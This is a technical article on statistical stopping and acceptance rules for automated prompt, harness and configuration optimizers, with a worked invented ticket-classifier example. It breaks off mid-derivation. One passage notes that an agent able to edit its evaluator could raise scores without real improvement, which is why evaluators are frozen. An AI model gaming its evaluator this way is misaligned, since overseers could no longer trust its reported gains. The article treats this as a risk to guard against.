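# When to stop optimizing a prompt, policy or configuration: statistical stopping rules for automated search

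## The optimization loop and the decisions to stop

A language model in a product runs with a prompt that describes the task, rules for when an agent uses which tool, and a configuration of the surrounding software. Automated optimizers now tune these. They propose a change, score the changed version on a limited set of test items, keep it if it scores better, and repeat. The procedure has no natural end. Stopping early may miss improvements that were a few tries away. Continuing takes more compute, and because the scores are noisy, the search can also replace a good version with a worse one that scored higher by chance. Statistical stopping rules replace the feeling that progress has slowed with a criterion whose error rates one can calculate.

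### The loop

The *incumbent* is the version currently kept as the best. A *proposer*, usually a language model that reads some of the incumbent's failures, writes one or more *challengers*. An *evaluator* then scores the outputs of both. It can be a test with known answers, a program, a person or a language model used as a judge. The *selection set* contains the items whose scores decide which version stays. An *acceptance* (papers also write "commit" or "promotion") is the replacement of the incumbent by a challenger, after which the next *round* begins. At the end, a careful user scores the winner on a *held-out set* of items that played no part in proposing or selecting.

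Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, put the central step into a formula. For an incumbent $c$, a challenger $c'$ and $n$ items, with $r = 1$ for a pass and $0$ for a fail, the measured gain is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r(c',x_i) - r(c,x_i)\right].$$

*Greedy acceptance* takes the challenger with the largest measured gain whenever that gain is above zero.

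*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses close to the simplest form of the loop to optimize a prompt. The experimenters split 100, 200 or 300 labelled examples into two halves, one for training and one for selection. They ran the current prompt on the training half and gave the prompt and its wrong answers to a proposer model, which wrote revised variants. They used the other half as the selection set. After at most three iterations, they scored the chosen prompt on a separate test set.

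An agent's policy, the rules by which it acts, usually lives in its *harness*. *RRSI* (2026) defines this as everything around the model's weights: prompts, tools, memory files, and the control flow that decides when the agent plans, acts or stops. In *Scale and Selection* (2026), the agent moves a simulated robot arm by looking at screenshots of a 3D interface. The incumbent harness runs on a batch of cases, and a second agent reads the results, looks for one general cause of failure and makes one coherent change to the code. The change has to pass the repository's test suite. The model, simulator, tasks and success detectors stay frozen. This is important because an agent that can edit the evaluator can raise the score without improving anything.

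Software configuration is the oldest of these uses. GEPA is an open-source optimizer whose proposer reads full execution traces, and its results include a cloud scheduling policy that cut costs by 40.2%. When the configuration is a list of numbers, the proposer need not be a language model. *Quantitative Performance Analysis of Stopping Criteria for CMA-ES* (Tanabe, 2026) examines a widely used algorithm that draws a batch of candidate settings from a normal distribution, ranks them by score and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. With ten numbers to set, the default batch is ten candidates. CMA-ES has a moving distribution instead of the incumbent used by the other optimizers, but its user must also decide when to stop.

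### An invented ticket classifier

In this invented example, a company uses a prompt to classify support tickets. The prompt's true accuracy over all possible tickets is 70%. Every challenger changes the outcome on 20% of tickets. One challenger in ten is truly better by 4 points, fixing errors on 12% of tickets and introducing errors on 8%. The other nine are worse by 2 points, fixing errors on 9% and introducing them on 11%. These proportions hold against every new incumbent, and each comparison uses fresh tickets unless stated otherwise.

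An optimizer that accepted everything would therefore lose 1.4 points a round on average. That loss is at the mild end of what Hu and Tang found when they let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items. Only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first generation improved on their incumbent, and the average effect lay between −0.2 and −13.5 points depending on the setting. The ticket example is also unrealistic in assuming that improvements never become rarer. A challenger can repair 12% of tickets only if the incumbent fails on at least 12%, which would no longer be true after five real improvements in a row raised the incumbent's score to 90%.

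Suppose the company compares one challenger with the incumbent on 100 tickets. Five statistical terms describe what can happen.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured value and the true one due to chance in which items were sampled. For a measured gain it is $\sqrt{(q-\Delta^2)/n}$, where $\Delta$ is the true gain, $n$ is the number of items, and $q$ is the share of *discordant* items, which one version passes and the other fails. With $q = 0.20$, $\Delta = 0.04$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is about 4.5 points, which is larger than the 4-point improvement the company hopes to find.

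A *confidence interval* turns this into a range. A measured gain of 4 points on 100 tickets has a 95% interval from roughly −5 to +13 points. Over many repetitions, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true gain.

The *null hypothesis* is the claim that the data would have to overturn, here that the challenger is no better than the incumbent. The *false positive rate* is the probability of accepting a challenger when that claim is true. Greedy acceptance on 100 tickets accepts about 46% of challengers that are exactly as good as the incumbent, and about 29% of those that are 2 points worse. *Power* is the probability of accepting a challenger that is better by a given amount, and it is about 78% for the 4-point improvement.

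Out of 100 challengers, the company would accept about 8 of the 10 good ones and 26 of the 90 bad ones. Roughly three acceptances in four would therefore be *false acceptances*, even though the false positive rate is 29%.

### Three decisions

An optimizer decides when to stop evaluating one challenger, whether to accept it, and when to stop the whole search. Descriptions of optimizers often don't distinguish these decisions, though errors in each have quite different consequences.

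Ending an evaluation early saves calls. In *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026), a candidate harness must compile and pass a five-case smoke test before it sees the full validation set, and the loop in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) also begins with a quick sanity check. These checks catch broken challengers. A statistical version would also drop a challenger that works but has fallen too far behind after, say, 40 tickets. Wrongly dropping a challenger loses only that challenger, and the search continues. *Tune Stopping Mechanisms (tune.stopper)*, from the documentation for Ray's configuration-tuning library, distinguishes schedulers, which stop single trials that perform poorly, from stoppers, which can also end the entire experiment.

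Acceptance is a judgement about one challenger, based on the evidence available at the time. According to GEPA's *Acceptance Criterion*, the summed score on a small batch must strictly improve by default, though an option also accepts ties. The default batch has three examples. On three randomly drawn tickets, a challenger that is 4 points better passes this test about 27% of the time and one that is 2 points worse passes about 20% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes them. However, passing only admits a candidate to a pool. The program with the highest total validation score wins at the end, according to *GEPA in depth*, a guide from the makers of DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language-model calls.

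Forward Future's *The self-improving champion loop* gives a much stricter recipe for prompts, policies and configurations. The challenger must beat the incumbent on untouched cases by a margin the user fixes before starting, without weakening any must-pass check. However, if the same cases decide acceptance round after round, they become in effect a selection set, and the winner's score on them will show *inflation*, an upward bias that selection creates.

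A false acceptance does more harm than missing a good challenger, because every later round starts from a worse prompt. After a miss, the ticket company goes through ten more challengers on average to reach the next good one.

Whether to stop the search depends on how good future challengers are likely to be, and the decision to accept or reject the latest one provides little evidence about that. Many tools nevertheless base the stop on these decisions, by counting rounds without improvement (the simplest *survival rule*), so any fault in the acceptance rule also affects when the search stops. A loose rule resets the counter each time a bad challenger is accepted by luck, which prolongs the search, while a strict rule lets the counter keep rising when it rejects challengers that were in fact better, which can end the search too early.

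### Why a search goes flat

When the best score stops rising, the log alone won't reveal why.

The proposer may be unable to produce anything better, in which case a different proposer might. In line with this, *SPEAR* (2026) instructs its optimizer agent to use its full evaluation budget and, on a plateau, to "try something radically different", such as a simpler prompt or a fresh start. It is uncertain how much changing the proposer helps. Hu and Tang found that stronger proposers made little difference to the share of harmful rewrites. GEPA users can at least check a run's saved statistics to see whether it spent its budget on near-duplicates, which are a symptom of this problem.

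The proposer may also be producing better versions that the evaluation is too noisy to detect. If the remaining improvements are worth 1 point and the standard error on a hundred tickets is 4.5 points, the ranking of challengers will be mostly luck. Adding test items would help, whereas changing the proposer would not, because the noise comes from the evaluation.

A search can use this limit as its stopping rule. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) compares three rules in an automated search for strategies with GPT-4.1. One stops the search once a statistical bar, calculated using the search's own early trials, rises above the best result so far. It stopped after 8 or 9 trials on every random seed and cost about $0.10, compared with $1.80 for a full run of 103 trials. A second rule, which gives the search a limited budget of statistical error, never stopped early. On new data, the confidence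 intervals for strategies from the short and full runs overlapped, which is weak evidence that they performed equally well. The paper claims the saving only for these runs. Still, being unable to certify any strategy as better is a decent reason to stop a search, even if better strategies exist.

Finally, further gains may exist, and the evaluation may be able to confirm them, but they may cost too much to pursue. *HarnessFlow* (2026) caps its search at a fixed number of refinement attempts for this reason, since each test task can take several model and tool calls. A cap on evaluations alone doesn't limit spending on the proposer. DSPy estimates that a medium-sized GEPA run makes 12 to 36 calls to the proposer, and that with a strong proposer and a cheap task model these often cost more than all the scoring.

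### What current optimizers do by default

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, write that a prompt search typically ends either after a fixed number of iterations or once performance converges. The fixed number is clearly more common in the current documentation of the main tools.

GEPA has no default stopping condition, and the source code in its *optimize_anything* raises an error if the user supplies none. GEPA's *Stop conditions* describes the choices, which include a maximum number of evaluator calls (the most common), a time limit, a target score and a number of iterations without improvement. The user has to pick that last number, and the examples use 30, 50 and 100 without explaining why. Several conditions can run together, and normally the first to trigger ends the search.

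In DSPy, GEPA requires exactly one of three budget settings. Stopping for lack of improvement requires an extra argument, which overrides the default budget stop according to the documentation, so anyone who uses it should also pass a budget condition. DSPy's MIPROv2, which searches over combinations of instructions and examples, runs a set number of trials, and its SIMBA optimizer runs eight steps regardless of the scores. The general-purpose library Gradient-Free-Optimizers also runs a fixed number of iterations unless the user adds a time limit, a target score or a no-improvement stop (*Stopping Conditions*).

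| Optimizer | What ends a run by default | Stop for lack of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, used directly | Nothing; the user must supply a condition | Optional |
| GEPA inside DSPy | A budget that the user must choose | Through an extra argument |
| MIPROv2 | A fixed number of trials ("light" preset) | None |
| SIMBA | Eight steps | None |
| Gradient-Free-Optimizers | A fixed number of iterations | Optional |
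| CMA-ES in the pycma library | Whichever criterion triggers first | On |

CMA-ES is the exception. Tanabe counts 15 stopping criteria in pycma, only three of which are budgets; the rest depend on the scores or the algorithm's internal state. He notes that budgets are the most common stopping criterion in his field and that good budgets are hard to choose in advance. But on 24 noiseless benchmark functions, two of the score-based criteria often triggered before the search had completely stagnated. These criteria also transfer badly to prompts. One requires recent scores to differ by less than $10^{-11}$, and on 100 pass-or-fail tickets, where scores move in steps of a whole point, only exact ties would satisfy it.

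DSPy's presets for GEPA illustrate how a typical budget is set. "Light", "medium" and "heavy" stand for 6, 12 and 18 candidates, which DSPy converts into about 1,330, 1,740 and 2,045 scoring calls for a program with two prompts and 100 validation examples. The formula uses only the number of prompts, the number of candidates and the size of the validation set, so the budget doesn't depend on noise or on anything discovered during the run. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) instead proposes calibrating the number of items per evaluation to each task's noise before the search begins.

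## Measuring how noisy the comparison is

A small pilot before the search can measure how noisy its comparisons will be. A measured gain differs from the true one because of which items are in the selection set, which outputs the model happens to produce on them, and how the judge, if there is one, marks those outputs. Each source of noise has a different remedy, so a user who knows only the total noise can't tell whether to add items, do more runs or use a better judge.

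### Items and outputs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as a random sample from a much larger population. Every item has an average score, which it would reach over endless repeated runs, and any single run deviates from that average by chance. Call the variance of the average scores between items $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ and the typical variance between runs on the same item $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$. With $n$ items and $r$ repetitions of each, the variance of the mean score is

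$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{out}}}{nr}.$$

Adding items shrinks both terms, while adding repetitions shrinks only the second. In Miller's example, the items' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ 1/12 and $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$ 1/6. Running every item twice then cuts the variance by a third, and more repetitions can never cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of items takes the same number of calls as running each item twice, but cuts the variance by half.

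In general, for a fixed number of calls $N = nr$, the variance is $(r\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{out}})/N$, which grows with $r$, so a call on a new item reduces the variance at least as much as a repeat call on an old one. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that used a pilot to divide the same budget and added new questions first. Repeating calls makes sense once the labelled items have run out, or when a new label costs far more than another call.

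Miller advises against trying to remove output noise by setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model pick its most probable output. In a true-or-false version of his example, this triples the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays at 1/4, but averaging repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it. Setting the temperature to zero may also change the behaviour under test.

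Comparing the incumbent with itself shows the output noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, with two samples from one model, so the true difference is zero. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. If the ticket prompt's result changed between runs on 10% of tickets, the second run would score at least 4 points higher than the first about 13% of the time on 100 tickets. However, this test doesn't measure item noise, because both runs use the same items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes published error bars that rest on repeated runs alone for this reason.

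### Paired differences

An optimizer needs the difference between two versions, and it can run both on the same items. For each item, score the difference as +1 if only the challenger passes, −1 if only the incumbent passes, and 0 if they agree. Let $b$ be the probability of +1 and $c$ the probability of −1. The true gain is then $\Delta = b - c$ and the share of discordant items is $q = b + c$. Squaring turns both +1 and −1 into 1, so the mean of the squared difference is $q$. A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, which gives

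$$\operatorname{Var} = q - \Delta^2 \quad \text{per item}.$$

For a good challenger in the ticket example, the variance of the difference is $0.20 - 0.0016 = 0.1984$ per ticket, which gives the standard error of 4.5 points on 100 tickets. If the company had tested the two prompts on separate samples of 100 tickets, the variances of the two scores would have summed to $0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.74 \times 0.26 = 0.40$ per ticket, and the standard error would have been 6.3 points. Pairing therefore halves the number of tickets needed for the same precision.

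Items on which both versions agree add no information about which one is better. Of 100 tickets, the versions agree on about 80, and the challenger is expected to win 12 of the other 20 and lose 8. Twenty tosses of a fair coin produce at least 12 heads a quarter of the time, so even a typical result for a good challenger is weak evidence.

Repetitions help more in a paired comparison than for a single score, because pairing cancels much of the variation in difficulty and leaves output noise as a larger share of what remains. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models on tests of correctness and found that output noise typically exceeded item noise in the paired differences. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for significance if the analysis ignores the pairing. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points,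 and also averaging over many outputs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Repetition still can't reduce the standard error below a floor. Suppose again that each ticket prompt's result changes between runs on 10% of tickets. About half of the 0.1984 is then output noise, and the variance per ticket with $r$ repetitions is $0.0984 + 0.10/r$. On 100 tickets, four repetitions reduce the standard error from 4.5 to 3.5 points, and infinitely many would reduce it to 3.1. Single runs on 400 tickets take the same number of calls as four repetitions on 100, and they reduce the standard error to 2.2 points.

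### How many items a test needs

A sample-size calculation starts from three choices: the smallest gain worth finding, the false positive rate and the power. The company wants to detect 4 points with 80% power and a false positive rate of 5%. The test is one-sided, since the company acts only if the challenger is better. The threshold for acceptance has to lie 1.645 standard errors above zero to keep false positives at 5%, and the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold to clear it 80% of the time. Setting $\Delta$ equal to 2.49 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

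$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,(q - \Delta^2)}{\Delta^2} = \frac{6.18 \times 0.1984}{0.0016} \approx 770.$$

Miller's version of the formula is two-sided, with 1.96 in place of 1.645, and would ask for about 970.

With 770 tickets per comparison, the company would accept about 8 of the 10 good challengers in every 100 and fewer than one of the 90 bad ones. Greedy acceptance on 100 tickets accepts about as many good challengers, but also 26 bad ones. The same 5% test on only 100 tickets would have about 22% power, and the challenger would have to be about 11 points better for the power to reach 80%. The number of tickets required grows roughly with the inverse square of the gain, so finding 1-point improvements would take over 12,000 tickets. Few companies have that many labelled tickets. Sequential tests, which can stop as soon as the evidence is clear, reduce the average number of tickets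 needed but don't change this scaling.

The number of items needed also depends heavily on $q$, so a pilot should run the incumbent against a few typical challengers. Hu and Tang measured a variance of roughly 0.03 to 0.2 per item for rewrites of an instruction. Over that range, detecting 4 points takes about 120 to 770 items. If there is no pilot, Wang's rule of thumb is to use $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy. For the ticket prompt this gives 0.21, close to the true value, but the rule comes from comparisons between different models, and a small edit to a prompt may change far fewer outcomes.

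All of this assumes that the items are independent. Ten tickets from one customer about one outage count as closer to one item than ten. Miller calculates *clustered* standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, they were three times as large as naive standard errors, which assume independence. The test would therefore need nine times as many items to reach the precision that the naive standard errors implied.

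### Language-model judges

The ticket classifier can be scored against known answers. If the prompt wrote replies to customers instead, the company would probably use a language model to judge them, and the judge would add errors. Suppose it marks each reply pass or fail and gets 5% of the marks wrong at random. The measured gain of a good challenger would shrink from 4 to 3.6 points, because the errors would hide some of its real wins, and the share of discordant items would rise from 20% to about 26%. The company would then need about 1,220 tickets instead of 770.

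The easiest thing to check is how often a judge repeats its own verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero in March and April 2026. Among the 16 that were run repeatedly, mean agreement between runs was 0.94 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences, and 0.91 on the harder JudgeBench. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) sent the same prompts twice to five newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and between 91% and 98% of verdicts on everyday questions stayed the same. Higher temperatures make judges less stable. When *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times each, the typical standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature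 1. The average scores ranked the responses almost equally well at every temperature, as expected if the extra noise was random.

A judge that always prefers the first of two answers is perfectly consistent but biased. Norman and colleagues found something close to this in Qwen 3 8B, which repeated 99% of its verdicts but was 19 points away from an even split between the first and second answer. Across all 21 judges, this *position bias* ranged from 0.2 to 19 points. It is much smaller in the newest models. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts changed when the answers were swapped than when the same comparison was repeated. The difference was 37 and 21 in 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 in 100 for the five from 2026. Asking in both orders and averaging the results removes position bias but doubles the number of judge calls.

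Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between the difference in length and the verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for every judge. Lukassen and colleagues added padding to the better answer, and all five 2026 judges ruled against it too often, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. Both findings can hold because natural differences in length come with differences in content, while padding adds only words. There is now less reason to worry that a search will learn to produce longer answers because the judge favors them. But if a rewrite makes answers wordier, the judge may now mark it down more than it deserves.

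Pairing cancels some judge bias. When the same judge marks both outputs on an item, being strict with everyone lowers both versions' scores but doesn't change the difference between them. A bias for or against whatever the challenger changed, such as tone, doesn't cancel. Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting an answer in an emotional tone swayed every kind of judge they tested.

### Panels of judges

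A panel of several judges looks like the natural remedy, and it would be one if the judges erred independently. Let each judge's error have variance $\sigma^2$ and let any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average of $m$ judges contains $m$ terms of size $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ terms of size $\rho\sigma^2$, all divided by $m^2$, which simplifies to

$$\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}\,\sigma^2.$$

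When the pairwise correlation between judges is $\rho = 0.5$, the average of three judges' scores has 67% of a single judge's variance, and the average of seven has 57%. Averaging infinitely many judges would still leave 50%, the same as averaging two independent judges.

Real panels are about this bad. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label the logical relation between sentences; 100 people had already labelled each item. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, and the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel's majority vote on every dataset. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models. But the correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were far more accurate.

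| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Worth this many independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Formula | 7 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The last column measures only how much averaging reduces variance. The three frontier models still had the most accurate majority vote on one of the two datasets Hossain and colleagues used to compare panels.

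It is less clear how to find judges that err differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer, which suggests mixing developers. However, Hossain and colleagues found that the frontier judges they tested from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were with each other (0.40). Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors between ordinary language models and models that return only a probability for each allowed answer. Hossain and colleagues did find a correlation of only about 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones.

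A panel also reduces only the judges' share of the noise. In the example with 5% wrong marks, averaging three judges at $\rho = 0.5$ would lower the number of tickets needed from 1,220 to about 1,070, and averaging seven would lower it to about 1,030. If more tickets are available, adding them is usually more worthwhile than adding judges.

Anyone using a panel of judges should average their marks on each item before calculating anything else. If ten judges mark 100 items, there are 100 observations, and a test that counts 1,000 will understate the uncertainty. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 answer pairs from one benchmark category. In 28% of the samples, the test on pooled votes found a significant difference that the test on items did not. In mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

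No panel can remove a bias that all its members share. We can write each judge's error as the sum of a common part $\beta$, a personal leaning and random noise. Averaging over judges shrinks the leanings, and averaging over items shrinks the noise, but neither changes $\beta$. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, rotate judges across items so that the personal leanings cancel, using no more judgments than a single judge would make. They note that shared bias stays in the panel's average. If every judge likes a friendlier tone enough to add 4 points to a challenger that is really 2 points worse, the measured gain will settle at +2, and adding judges and tickets will make the company more certain of that wrong figure.

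Only a reference from outside the panel can expose such a bias. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) let a judge pick the winning prompt in a search without labels. This method beat other label-free methods on 13 of 16 reasoning tasks. On a geometric shapes task, however, the prompt the judge picked reached 59.8% accuracy, while a prompt picked from the same pool using labels reached 71.2%. A few hundred labelled items would reveal a gap of that size.

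### Choosing a subset of items

Scoring every challenger on every item is often impractical, so most optimizers use a subset. A random subset gives an unbiased estimate, and the formulas above apply to it directly. *HoloCosm* (2026), which studies how to shorten benchmarks, calls random selection a strong baseline on average but finds that the quality of the subset varies considerably from draw to draw. A search usually draws one subset and keeps it throughout, so an unlucky draw can affect the whole run, in addition to the selection effects that reuse causes.

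Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization*, choose evaluation examples by grouping the training examples by meaning, sampling from each group in proportion to its size and adding pairs that are as unlike each other as possible. During the search, they look for examples on which the model's confidence rises and falls together across prompts, and replace some of them with dissimilar ones. In one case, a fifth of the examples correlated above 0.9 with others. With 20 examples, this method improved accuracy by 1.6 to 3.1% over the best alternative selection method and at least halved the standard deviation of the results.

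Those gains are useful and take little extra computation, but a score from 20 items is still noisy. A random 20 tickets would give a standard error of 10 points, and better coverage can only reduce the part of it that comes from an unbalanced mix of tickets. Sampling from each group in proportion to its size is the safe part of the method. The unusual pairs overrepresent rare cases relative to real use, so the subset's score no longer estimates the product's accuracy unless the user reweights it. Replacing items during a run also makes scores from different rounds incomparable, so the user has to score the incumbent again on the new set.

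Testing only on items that the incumbent fails hides the errors that a challenger introduces on the other items. This is the most tempting shortcut because the failed items are the ones with room for improvement. In the ticket example, the incumbent gets 30% of tickets wrong. A good challenger fixes 12 in 30 of these and a bad one fixes 9 in 30, so both would look like large improvements.

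## Stopping after the incumbent survives several challenges

A survival rule uses only a counter to decide when to end a search. The counter goes up by one whenever the incumbent withstands a challenge and resets to zero whenever a challenger is accepted. The search ends when the counter reaches k. Each comparison is noisy, so what a streak of survivals means depends on how often the acceptance rule is right.

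### Variants of the rule

People who train neural networks call the required streak *patience*. Under the formal definition in *Don't stop me now* (2026), training stops after T epochs (passes through the training data) in a row with no improvement in the validation score, and a tie doesn't count as an improvement. The user then keeps the best version, which is T epochs old.

GEPA's default follows the same convention, so the incumbent wins ties. This matters a lot on small batches. Two equally good ticket prompts that disagree on 20% of tickets will tie 56% of the time on a batch of three. The challenger replaces the incumbent 22% of the time if the incumbent wins ties, and 78% of the time if the challenger wins them.

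Some searches require a challenger to beat the incumbent by a minimum margin. *Sampling-based Continuous Optimization for Messenger RNA Design* (2026) counts an iteration as an improvement only if it beats the best value so far by enough. *HERO* (2026), a prompt optimizer for program generation, compares four challengers with the incumbent in each round and accepts the best one only if its estimated gain exceeds 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy. With 100 tickets, a margin that small does little to offset the noise, lowering the share of good challengers accepted from 78% to 71% and the share of bad ones from 29% to 22%. Both searches try several candidates per round, so k should count challengers rather than rounds. For example, if the incumbent survives five rounds with four challengers each, that counts as 20 survivals.

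Forward Future's champion-and-challenger recipe requires a challenger to beat the incumbent, called the champion, by a margin, and keeps the champion if the outcome is uncertain. Each round changes one thing in response to a recorded failure and tries the result on a working set. The user freezes a promising challenger before running it on the untouched cases. The search ends at a target score, at the budget limit or when there is "no progress", but the recipe doesn't specify how many failed challengers count as no progress. It also requires a log of every challenger, which can support better conclusions than a count of failures alone.

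A stopping rule can also count consecutive rounds with little change, rather than challenges the incumbent has survived. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) studied a loop in which a writer drafts an answer and a critic comments on it. The loop stops when the draft's meaning, measured with text embeddings, has barely changed for two rounds in a row. On 60 test questions, this used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. However, stopping after the first draft used 86% fewer tokens and scored slightly higher, so the loop was probably not improving the answers, and almost any early stop would have looked safe. Picking the best-scoring round of each run would have added 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some of that gain must be luck, since it comes from choosing the highest of several noisy scores.

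All of these counters discard the margin of each loss, so ten challengers that each lost by one ticket produce the same count as ten that each lost by twenty. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026), in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, point out that a rejected challenger leaves the incumbent's score unchanged, so a flat score is little evidence of the quality of the proposals. In one of their runs, on spreadsheet tasks, validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with further gains after an apparent plateau as late as round 11.

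### What k straight survivals show

Suppose every challenger displaces the incumbent with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of k survivals in a row is then $(1-p)^k$. A streak is evidence against any p that would make it unlikely, and the largest p that still gives the streak a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^k = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

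Two survivals only show that p is below 78%. Ten lower the bound to 26%, and it takes 29 to reach 10%. For a long streak of k survivals, the bound is about 3/k, so the values of 30, 50 and 100 in GEPA's examples give bounds of about 10%, 6% and 3%.

The time needed to collect a streak follows from a short recursion. Let $s = 1 - p$ be the survival probability and $E_k$ the average number of challenges until the first run of k survivals. The search first needs a run of $k-1$, which takes $E_{k-1}$ challenges on average, and then one more challenge. With probability $1-s$ that challenge succeeds and everything starts again. So $E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + (1-s)E_k$, or $E_k = (E_{k-1}+1)/s$, which gives

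$$E_k = \frac{1}{s} + \frac{1}{s^2} + \dots + \frac{1}{s^k} = \frac{1-s^k}{(1-s)\,s^k}.$$

Mane (2023), in *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k*, derives the same mean by a different method, along with the variance, and notes that both agree with William Feller's results.

| Survivals in a row (k) | 95% upper bound on p | Average challenges needed if p = 10% | Average challenges needed if p = 34% |
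|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 63% | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 45% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 10 | 26% | 19 | 180 |
| 29 | 10% | 200 | over 450,000 |

The bound holds for k challenges that the user fixed in advance. A user following a survival rule instead waits for a streak of k survivals, which will eventually occur for any p below 100%. If p is 80%, two survivals in a row take 30 challenges on average, and a user who then calculates the 78% bound will always be wrong because p is above it. The whole log is better evidence. For example, 7 displacements in 20 rounds suggest a p of about 35%, whatever happened in the last two.

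Even a correct bound on p only describes how often challengers win. It limits the rate of real improvements only if the comparison can detect them, so the incumbent's streak means little if the test has low power.

### The ticket search at k = 2

In the ticket example, greedy acceptance on 100 fresh tickets lets in about 8 good and 26 bad challengers out of every 100, so p is about 34%. With k = 2, the search stops after 3.8 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. In 44% of runs, it stops after two rounds because the original prompt survives both challenges. In about 71% of runs, the search stops before the proposer has written a better challenger. A company that concludes from this stop that the prompt can't be improved would usually be relying on two to four bad challengers.

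Under greedy acceptance, raising k lowers the final accuracy on average. A round raises true accuracy by 4 points if it accepts a good challenger and lowers it by 2 points if it accepts a bad one. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average to a loss of 0.2 points a round. The average change over a whole run is this figure times the average number of rounds, so a larger k means a larger loss. The table compares greedy acceptance with a rule that accepts only challengers that measure at least 5 points better than the incumbent. That rule accepts 46% of the good challengers and 7% of the bad ones.

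| Acceptance on 100 tickets | k | Average rounds | Average change in true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain | 2 | 3.8 | −0.8 points |
| Any gain | 5 | 20 | −4 points |
| Gain of at least 5 points | 2 | 2.4 | +0.1 points |
| Gain of at least 5 points | 5 | 7.2 | +0.4 points |
| Gain of at least 5 points | 10 | 20 | +1.0 points |

Greedy acceptance with k = 5 and the 5-point margin with k = 10 both take about 20 rounds, so they use about the same number of tickets. On average, greedy acceptance leaves the company 4 points worse off, while the margin leaves it 1 point better off. A stricter acceptance rule also needs a larger k, because with the margin and k = 2, 79% of runs end before anything has changed.

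A loose acceptance rule can also keep a search going when no improvements are left to find. Suppose every challenger is 2 points worse than the incumbent. A greedy rule would still accept 29% of them, so it would take about 100 rounds to reach ten rejections in a row, with about 29 false acceptances.

These figures assume that both versions run on fresh tickets in every round. Many optimizers instead keep the incumbent's old score. An incumbent that scored well by luck then becomes hard to beat, so its survival is even weaker evidence for stopping.

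### Patience that grows with the search

In the ticket example, p stays constant because every challenger is an edit of the current incumbent. Suppose instead that the proposer ignores the incumbent and draws versions from an unchanging pool. Suppose also that the evaluator has no noise and that no two versions are equally good. The versions are then *exchangeable*, meaning that their qualities are equally likely to appear in any order.

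After t versions, the search looks at k more. The best of all t + k versions is equally likely to sit in any position, so the probability that it lies among the first t is

$$P(\text{no new best in } k \text{ tries after } t) = \frac{t}{t+k}.$$

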